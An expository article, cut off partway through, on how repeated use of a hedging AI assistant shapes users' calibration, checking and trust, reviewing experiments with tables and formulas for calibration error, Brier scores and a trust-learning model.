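# How Repeated Use of a Hedging AI Assistant Changes the Way People Judge Uncertainty

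## What hedging, calibration and epistemic habits are

A hedge is a word, phrase or number that signals less than full certainty in a claim. An AI assistant hedges when it says a rash is "probably" an allergy, begins an answer about an old tax rule with "I'm not sure", or puts the chance of a train strike on Friday at 70%. A hedging assistant is one that hedges regularly, whether or not its hedges are accurate. A single hedge matters only for the question at hand, but reading several a day for two years may change how sure a user feels of her own answers, when she checks, when she admits that she does not know, and whether she still makes up her mind before reading the reply.

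One of two rival predictions about her is that she learns to think in probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in which novices judged images of white blood cells, sets out the reasoning. Outcome feedback, which tells people the right answer after they make a judgement, has a poor record of teaching them how sure to be. A probability from an AI gives them an example, in each case, of how much certainty a capable judge would express. A learner might pick up from these examples which cases are hard, or at least how cautious to be in general.

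The other prediction is that the user leaves the judging to the assistant. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, grants that a helpful system may show people better evidence and strategies, but it may also reduce their need to search, compare sources, look into what is uncertain or form their own view. *Althea* (2026), a study of fact-checking tools, goes further, drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that responsible judgement requires a person to be the source of her own act of judging. On this account, a system that hands a user even a correct conclusion replaces her judgement. Hedging does not necessarily prevent this, because she can copy the assistant's "probably" as easily as its "yes".

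Both predictions could be true of the same person. She might get better at putting a number on her confidence while checking less and less, so it helps to separate the parts of "judgement" before asking how an assistant affects it.

### The four habits

Epistemic habits are a person's routine ways of judging confidence, checking claims, withholding an answer and revising beliefs. Researchers have measured four of them in work on AI.

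Stating confidence is the easiest epistemic habit to record. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict other people's incomes and give a percentage for how sure they were of each prediction. They were studying confidence alignment, in which a person's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence a partner expresses. Psychologists had already seen this between humans. Percentages make the drift visible, but verbal hedges are harder to handle because they have no fixed value. The linguist George Lakoff argued in 1973 that hedges make concepts fuzzier or less fuzzy. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) object on similar grounds to the common practice of scoring "probably" as a single figure, and they asked readers for a lower and an upper bound instead.

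Checking needs to be defined more strictly than it usually is. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes a claim that a certain sports drink helps people who seldom exercise, backed only by a trial on trained athletes. Checking this claim means asking whether the people studied are the people the claim is about. Accuracy is a poor measure of checking, because a user can ask that question and still get the answer wrong, while a user who only copies a good assistant's verdicts will be right most of the time. Engineers call a related problem automation complacency, in which people check an automated aid less because it usually works.

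The sports-drink case also shows when a person should withhold an answer. The trial provides no evidence about adults who do not train, so she should answer neither yes nor no. Philosophers call this suspension of judgement, which means declining to answer because one does not know enough. To measure it, an experimenter has to offer "I don't know" as a real option and, ideally, penalize wrong guesses. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) did both in one of its studies, which asked hard questions about films. Participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for abstaining, so a guess paid on average only if its chance of being right was above one half. The habit of withholding answers therefore depends on the habit of judging confidence, because a person has to know her own chances to know when to abstain.

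Judging before looking is the hardest of the four to observe. A user normally sees the assistant's answer before she decides what she thinks. In work on epistemic transfer, Trattner contrasts this with an interface that shows the evidence and requires an initial judgement before it reveals the assistant's answer. Without such an interface, nobody can observe whether a user formed a view before seeing the answer. Trattner warns that asking her provides only her own report of the sequence.

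Reliance means acting on the assistant's answer. It overlaps with these habits but is distinct from them, because people with excellent habits and people with none may rely on a very accurate assistant to the same extent. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows right answers and rejects wrong ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

A person is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example that answers held with 75% confidence should be right 75% of the time. The same definition applies to AI systems. Calibration can only describe a set of judgements, because a single claim made with 70% confidence either comes true or does not. People's usual error is over-extremity, which means giving probabilities closer to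 0% or 100% than their knowledge warrants.

Discrimination is the ability to be more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. Psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity and forecasters call it resolution, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats the two as the same thing.

Two measures recur in the research, expected calibration error and the Brier score. For the first, researchers sort a person's answers into groups by stated confidence. For each group *b*, let *n<sub>b</sub>* be the number of answers, *p<sub>b</sub>* the confidence stated and *a<sub>b</sub>* the share that were right; *N* is the total number of answers and *ā* the share right overall. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the groups:

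$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - p_b \rvert$$

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, is the average squared distance between the probability given and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The score itself needs no groups, but in 1973 Allan Murphy showed that, with the answers grouped as before, it splits into three parts, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives their standard names:

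$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(p_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability measures error, so zero means perfect calibration. Resolution measures discrimination and is subtracted because more of it improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers were right overall.

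Suppose a user answers twenty questions without help. She is 90% sure of ten answers and gets seven right, and she is 60% sure of the other ten and gets six right. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so her expected calibration error is 0.10. Reliability is the average squared gap, (0.20² + 0²) / 2 = 0.02. Her overall accuracy is 13/20, or 65%, and her accuracy in each group differs from that by 0.05, so resolution is 0.05² = 0.0025. Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

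The table sets her beside three variations, each with thirteen right answers out of twenty.

| What she does | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (7 of 10 right), 60% (6 of 10 right) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.245 |
| Lowers each 90% to 70%, changes nothing else | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.225 |
| Gives 65% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
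| 90% (9 of 10 right), 60% (4 of 10 right) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.185 |

In the second row she is perfectly calibrated, though she has learned nothing about any of the questions. She only needed to know that she is right about 70% of the time when she says "90%". Her resolution has not changed, because she is no better at telling her good answers from her bad ones. A user who merely picked up a more cautious tone from her assistant could gain calibration without discrimination in the same way. The same shift would harm someone who needed no correction. If she had started in the second row and lowered each 70% to 50%, her calibration error would have risen from zero to 0.10.

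The last row shows the reverse. Her calibration error is as large as in the first row, but her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones far better, and her Brier score is better than in both perfectly calibrated versions. A study that reported only calibration error would show no difference between the first and last rows.

Extreme cases also show that calibration and discrimination are separate. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow the example of a doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated, but the estimate doesn't help predict the sex of any particular baby. In the terms of *Calibration in Context* (2026), a forecaster who always quotes the overall rate is calibrated but does not discriminate at all. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes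 the opposite case, someone who attaches 99% confidence to every wrong answer. If every right answer gets a higher figure, the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the person is still wildly overconfident.

Calibration and discrimination are also improved in different ways. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that a fixed rescaling can often repair an AI system's calibration after the fact. Improving discrimination requires information about the individual cases. In an experiment with people, Stone and Opel likewise found that training in one ability did not improve the other.

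They caution that when people rate their confidence in being right, as in the table, the uncertainty term depends on how many answers they got right, so it varies from person to person and changes with training. The term also limits how large resolution can be, so comparisons between people can be misleading. Asking for the probability of something outside the person avoids this problem. In the white-blood-cell experiment, people judged whether a cell was cancerous, and half of the cells were, so uncertainty was 0.25 for everyone.

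### With the AI, about the AI, and without it

Studies of AI assistance report three measures that are easy to confuse: how well people perform with the AI, how well they judge its reliability, and how well they make judgments without it afterwards.

Performance with the AI is the joint result of the person and the assistant. If our user gets nine in ten tax questions right with the assistant open, the score depends on her, the assistant and how she uses it, so we can't tell from the score how much she contributed.

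Her judgement of the assistant's reliability is about that particular tool. She may have learned that its "probably" is right nine times in ten, which is useful but doesn't help her judge how sure to be of her own recollection of the tax code. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) isolated this kind of judgement in an experiment. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's verdict on which colour had the most, with a confidence figure, and had to decide whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could not rely on their own eyes, and anything they learned was about the AI.

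Unaided judgement afterwards means how a person judges once they no longer have the AI. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which show when the person later works without it. Good results with a tool do not guarantee good results after it, and *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a negative correlation between the two.

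Only an unaided test, which measures what people do after the AI has been taken away, can show that a habit has changed. While the assistant is present, a user who states sensible probabilities may be copying them from the screen. A user who has stopped checking may be responding reasonably to a tool with a good record, and might start checking again with a worse one. Removing the assistant rules out both explanations, because the user then has to decide for herself how confident to be, whether to check and when to admit ignorance.

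A fall in performance when the AI is removed, however, is not evidence of harm. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that it may only mean a useful resource is missing, much as an accountant slows down without a spreadsheet. Testing for harm requires comparing people's unaided performance before and after they use the AI. Li, Yang and colleagues made this comparison possible by having participants make forty decisions alone, forty with the AI and forty alone again.

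Even then, people may have changed just through practice, so Trattner's protocol for testing epistemic transfer also includes a comparison group. The conclusion can depend on which group is chosen. In his invented example, people who practised with an AI later score 70% without it, people who practised without an AI also score 70%, and people who did not practise score 60%. The AI users have learned something, but no more than they would have by working alone.

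Habits need to be tested without the assistant, because a user whose sense of her own certainty has shifted takes it into conversations, votes and meetings where she consults nobody. Philosophers of extended cognition object that a tool can be part of a person's thinking and that unaided performance is not the only legitimate standard. Their objection is fair for many practical purposes if the assistant is always within reach, but it doesn't apply to situations where she decides without it.

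The unaided test also needs a delay and new questions, because repeated questions may measure memory for old answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested people immediately after removing the AI, and deliberately describes gains that "carry over" rather than learning. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, but says that even a one-week test cannot establish effects that last for months.

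## How users respond to a hedge in a single exchange

By default, AI assistants hedge far less often than they make mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to find it among 24. When the models worked from pictures, between a third and almost half of the pieces they placed were wrong, yet each model expressed general doubt on fewer than 1% of turns. They more often asked which piece the person meant, but still on only 3% of turns for GPT-4.1, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5. This puzzle is an unusual task for an assistant, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work in which models rarely put their confidence into words unless the prompt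 called for it. An assistant that hedges regularly has therefore probably been instructed or trained to do so.

### How well the wording tracks accuracy

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked a range of models short factual questions and converted the wording of each reply into a confidence score, using a small program they had trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences. They measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives some of their results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, counting refusals to answer as zero confidence.

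| Model | Default wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The instruction to hedge made Claude Sonnet 4's wording much more informative, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The same instruction did almost nothing for GPT-5, whose numbers were far more useful than its words. These are 2025 models and their ranking has probably changed since, but the size of the difference between models matters more than the ranking. The word "probably" may be quite informative from one assistant and almost uninformative from another, and users can't tell which from the word alone.

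Instructions can improve hedging only to a limited extent, because a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUROC figures for many methods of extracting a model's confidence on factual questions, and most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. It also estimates that a model would have to discard more than half of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% of answers to 5% by withholding the doubtful ones. An assistant that hedged its doubtful answers instead would have to hedge most of its right answers before 95% of its unhedged answers were right.

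Models also have trouble choosing a word for a probability, even when they are given the number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated forecasts with known probabilities and had nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4, describe each forecast with one of seven phrases ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually gave the same phrase to the same forecast, but they did not reliably give stronger phrases to higher probabilities. They did much worse with a second set of phrases, which described how firm the forecast itself was. Giving the models the exact figures, instead of having them work these out from samples, did not eliminate the problem.

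Most of this research is in English, where a model's expressed confidence seems most reliable. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models in seven languages and found them significantly better calibrated in English than in every other language except French. Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to attach a confidence phrase to its answers on a multiple-choice exam. When it used an emphatic phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o also followed local habits of speech, using mostly weak phrases such as "I think" in Japanese, while 80% of its phrases in Mandarin were emphatic.

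### What readers take from the wording

Readers overestimate how likely an AI's answer is to be right when it comes without a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Many of the questions were too specialized for participants to answer alone, so they relied mostly on the explanation. The researchers measured the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They picked questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

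Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. They also describe a "discrimination gap," meaning that the model's internal confidence, which the explanations did not convey, distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants did.

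In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each step up made participants more confident in the answer (UC Irvine, 2025). When the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. The researchers also varied the length of the explanations, and longer ones raised participants' confidence although they were no more accurate. "I am not sure" may therefore lower confidence less at the top of four fluent paragraphs than above a single line. Participants judged 40 questions each in one session, and the researchers didn't test how they judged anything without the AI afterwards.

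Rathi and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by leaving out the answer. Their participants read a hard geography question and the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. In English, they relied on emphatic openings 66% of the time, and on plain ones, such as "The answer is...", even more often. Plain statements come across as the most confident, and assistants produce them by default.

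The participants were bilingual, with 45 each for French, German and Japanese, and each saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language. The Japanese speakers relied more on replies with a confidence phrase of any strength in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely soften their statements, so they probably treat a hedge as a weaker sign of doubt. GPT-4o's extra hedges in Japanese therefore don't protect its readers much. Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying the share of emphatic answers that were wrong by the share of emphatic answers that people relied on, which gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the two shares come from different sets of questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong emphatic answers as readily as on right ones.

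Speakers of different languages also disagree about how much confidence a phrase conveys. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest phrases as less confident. The study had only seven to ten raters per language, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The Japanese ratings don't contradict the Japanese result on reliance, since a reader can see only moderate confidence in a reply and still act on it.

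### Whether hedges improve decisions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large experiments on how people respond to hedges. They gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and chosen the questions so that half the answers were wrong. One of the three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but").

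| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. This difference may have arisen because users interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed them to the AI's limitations, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed them to a hard question or conflicting sources.

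It is odd that these hedges helped at all, because the researchers had placed them at random and they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because this AI was wrong half the time, so any reason to doubt it was a fairly good one. The same hedges could do harm on a better assistant, and the study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. In the impersonal group, participants answered correctly 32.8% of the time when the AI was wrong and unhedged, and 48.0% when it was wrong and hedged, a gain of 15.2 points. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, a loss of 11.7 points. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the average effect of a randomly placed hedge, in percentage points, is

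$$15.2\,(1-p) - 11.7\,p$$

This is zero when *p* is about 0.57. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, each hedge would lower its users' accuracy by about 9 points. First-person hedges had a gain of 8.4 points and a loss of 3.0, so their net effect is zero when *p* is about 0.74, and they would lower accuracy by about 2 points at nine in ten. The calculation assumes that people would react to a better assistant in the same way, and it rests on an exploratory analysis. Still, it shows why a result from an AI with 50% accuracy can't be applied to one that is usually right.

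The hedges also prompted some checking. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Among people with no AI the figure was 93%, so the hedge restored only a small part of the searching that the AI had displaced. The experiment took about 20 minutes, and the group without the AI had never had it, so the results don't show whether hedges have effects that last after people stop using the AI.

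One reason for the modest effect on checking may be that a hedge doesn't identify what to check. A reader who sees "I may be wrong about some of this" in a long reply still has to find out which part. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a display that ranked the doubtful parts of a long answer, gave grounds for assessing each one and offered ways to respond. The sample was small, but the 18 participants verified answers more efficiently with the fuller display and found the work less demanding.

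Informative confidence scores help people much more than random hedges do. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that gave recommendations and its confidence in them. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of participants' decisions by 20% (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%). Miscalibrated scores improved it by 2%, and possibly not at all. High confidence led people to accept wrong recommendations, and miscalibrated low confidence led them to reject correct ones.

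The 20% may not be due entirely to calibration, since calibrated scores that vary from puzzle to puzzle also help distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants found the AI more useful when it expressed high confidence, so a company that wants satisfied users has some reason to keep hedges rare.

### Where the hedge falls

Poelitz and colleagues separated the effect of hedging at all from the effect of hedging when it is warranted. Their 210 British participants played the instruction-giver in the puzzle, who can see the target pattern but not the piece the AI has chosen. They read recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 up to a particular reply. They then rated how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to have picked the right piece, and chose whether to accept the move or intervene. Their choices did not affect the recorded game. The AI's moves were right 36% of the time.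 Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, plus hedges that the researchers put on wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

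With the original message, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A description of about five words helped a good deal, even without a hedge, because participants could compare the chosen piece with the one they wanted.

The researchers knew which moves were wrong, and in the third version they put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants in this version accepted 34% of the hedged moves, while the group that read the same descriptions without hedges accepted 59% of them. They accepted 74% of the right moves, compared with 79% in the group without hedges, a difference that could easily be chance. They judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

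No real assistant can hedge like this, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong. The fourth version used hedges that an assistant could actually produce. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 in a separate request for the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one, and calculated the entropy of its reply:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one piece and rises as the probability spreads out. A hedge appeared whenever entropy exceeded 1.34, roughly its value when the probability is split evenly among four pieces.

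This rule flagged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. Participants still accepted moves less often when they were hedged. Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% when a hedge fell on a right move, and from 57% to 41% when it fell on a wrong one, so the hedges reduced acceptance of right moves more. Neither drop is firmly established, because the first rests on 13 moves and the researchers report no significance test for it, while the second was not significant (p = 0.22). The overall comparison is more secure. People who saw these hedges were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the well-placed hedges, and no better than people who saw none.

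Poelitz and colleagues also found a pattern that partly explains why the model's uncertainty was such a poor guide. When they made the instructions vaguer, errors and entropy rose together, but when they added look-alike pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% while entropy barely changed. The model had often moved its probability from the right piece to a single look-alike, and was almost as confident as before. Hedges based on entropy will therefore tend to appear when the user's request is vague, which she could have noticed herself, and to be missing when the model has confused two similar things, which she can't see.

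### What an answer without a hedge conveys

Once an assistant hedges some answers, the lack of a hedge on the others is also a signal. Suppose GPT-5.5 hedged in the picture version of the puzzle whenever its entropy was above its median. By Poelitz and colleagues' figures, about 200 of every 300 placements would be right, and it would hedge on 68% of the wrong placements and 41% of the right ones.

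| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 82 | 68 | 55% |
| Not hedged | 118 | 32 | 79% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 67% |

A user who knew these figures would be right to trust an unhedged placement more than the average one. But one in five unhedged placements would still be wrong, and she might take the missing hedge to mean that a placement is certainly correct. An assistant that hedges sometimes could therefore make its unhedged errors more persuasive than if it had never hedged.

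The evidence that people respond like this is weak. Participants who saw hedges based on the model's uncertainty accepted 62% of the errors that the hedges missed, while the group without hedges accepted 56% of the same moves. The researchers did not test this difference on its own, and it is small enough to be noise. Participants who saw the hedges also rated the missed errors as somewhat more likely to be right (67 out of 100, against 61). But they thought the AI sounded less confident in them (79 against 87), so the unhedged replies had not come to sound surer. In the group with well-placed hedges, acceptance of missed errors fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because seeing some justified hedges made those participants read the other descriptions more carefully.

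The medical experiment is no more decisive. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with 80.9% of answers when the AI never hedged. In the groups where it hedged half the time, they agreed with 79.5% of the unhedged answers if the hedges were in the first person and 84.7% if they were impersonal. The published analysis does not test whether either figure differs from 80.9%. Rathi and colleagues found that readers take a plain statement as a confident one, but all their participants also saw hedged replies, so the finding can't show whether the hedges made the plain statements more convincing.

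All three experiments may also have been too short to show how users interpret a missing hedge. Users can only find meaning in its absence if they have come to expect one, and participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had eight answers in which to form that expectation. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year has had far more time to form it and to learn how often the unhedged answers are wrong.

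## How users learn what an assistant's confidence is worth

A person who uses the same assistant repeatedly can learn how far to trust its stated confidence. If the answers it gives at 90% keep turning out wrong, she may start to read "90%" as closer to 70%. She may also start to act on its hesitant answers if they keep turning out right. These adjustments would let her use even a badly calibrated assistant well, but to make them she has to find out which answers were right.

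### Learning with a verdict every time

Li and Steyvers gave people nearly ideal conditions for learning how much to trust an AI's confidence. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four AIs in their coloured-dots task, where the AI's confidence figure was the only clue to whether it was right. All four AIs were right half the time and differed only in their confidence figures. Participants judged 50 answers in about nine minutes, earned a cent for each correct judgement, and saw each outcome immediately.

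| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 answers | Last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds, but only 19% in the last ten. The reversed AI, which gave its highest confidence figures when it was wrong, was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants still judged at most 12 of the last 20 answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

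So people can learn within minutes to correct for an AI that consistently overstates or understates its confidence. But these AIs were easy to learn from, because their confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones so cleanly that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the answers correctly (an AUROC above 0.99). Real models' confidence is far less informative, so their users have a much weaker pattern to learn from.

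### How one error changes the translation

Li and Steyvers describe a participant's translation with two numbers, baseline trust *b* and sensitivity *w*:

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the confidence the AI states in round *t*, and *v<sub>t</sub>* is how likely the participant thinks it is that the AI is right. The model is "linear in log odds" because its logarithms are log odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. A participant with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 believes every figure as stated. A higher *b* makes all the AI's answers seem more likely to be right, and a higher *w* makes the participant respond more strongly to differences between the figures. At *w* = 0 the participant ignores the figures, and below zero she takes higher stated confidence as a sign that the AI is less likely to be right.

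After each round the participant adjusts both numbers by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning:

$$\delta_t = g_t - v_t$$

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The verdict *g<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error *δ<sub>t</sub>* is how far the verdict differed from what she expected, and the learning rates *α<sub>b</sub>* and *α<sub>w</sub>* set how much that error changes each number.

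On average, participants started with trust of 0.60 and sensitivity of 0.69. The log odds of 90% are 2.20, so a typical new user interprets "90%" as log odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89%. Suppose the answer is wrong and both learning rates are 0.18. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. Trust falls by 0.18 × 0.89, to 0.44, and sensitivity falls by 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20, to 0.34. The user then interprets the next "90%" as log odds of 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.20 = 1.18, or about 76%.

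| The AI states | Newcomer hears | After one wrong answer at 90% | After one right answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 76% | 90% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| 10% | 29% | 43% | 27% |

The wrong answer lowers her trust in "90%" by thirteen points, while a right one would have raised it by only one, because she was expecting it. At these learning rates, she would need six right answers in a row at 90% to get back to where she started. Less intuitively, the bottom row shows that a confident error makes the AI's least confident answers seem more reliable to her, because she now gives less weight to its figures in general.

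The rate of 0.18 is an illustration, taken from the middle of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model. The rates they estimated depended on the AI and on whether its answer was right. With the overconfident AI, trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). People therefore adjusted their trust faster after the outcomes that exposed their AI's over- or underconfidence.

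All the groups initially interpreted "50%" as roughly 65%. By the fiftieth round, by the model's estimates, they interpreted it as 13% from the overconfident AI, 57% from the standard one and 92% from the underconfident one. Participants who learned to read the reversed AI finished with a sensitivity of −2.15, while those who didn't finished at 0.01. The second group had stopped using the AI's figures, which is one way users can come to ignore hedges entirely.

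Learning to read an assistant's "90%" as 70% teaches a user about the AI, but it does not change how sure she is of her answers or show her that her own "90%" may need the same correction.

### Recovery after confident errors

In an older experiment, trust recovered slowly and incompletely after a few bad answers, although according to the rule a long run of good ones should repair the damage. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to ten cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right. The 60-question session lasted about seven minutes. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. Participants saw the outcome after each bet. One group saw only an ordinary system that was right 70% of the time. Another saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong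 ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary answers. The researchers also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Bets correct up to question 40 | Bets correct after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
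| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, participants almost fully regained their ability to tell when the system was right, but they kept betting less. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust and conclude that trust does not easily recover. Their main comparison shows a wider gap in correct bets, 89% against 78%, but they don't specify which questions it covers. The drop after a single error was small and could have been due to chance.

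The design probably made the errors unusually memorable. When the system worked normally, every answer with confidence above 55% was right, so five errors at 70% or more broke a perfect pattern. The system also never went above 85% again, so participants had no chance to see very high confidence justified. The experiment shows that a short burst of confident errors can make people cautious for the rest of a seven-minute session, but it can't show how long the caution lasts in someone who returns the next day.

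Correct answers given with very low confidence harmed betting less than confident errors did. People earned 5.2 cents per question with the ordinary system, 4.2 after a run of underconfident answers and 4.0 after a run of confident errors. Mistrust also spread between subjects. When the errors were all in mathematics, people bet less on trivia too, and vice versa, though bets fell more in the subject where the errors had occurred. If an assistant is excellent at one subject and poor at another, users may therefore need to interpret its confidence differently in each, and they seem to learn to do this only partly.

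### Telling users that the figures are off

One shortcut is to tell people what is wrong with the AI's confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants guessed the city, saw the AI's guess and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Everyone practised on ten photographs and then did thirty more without feedback.

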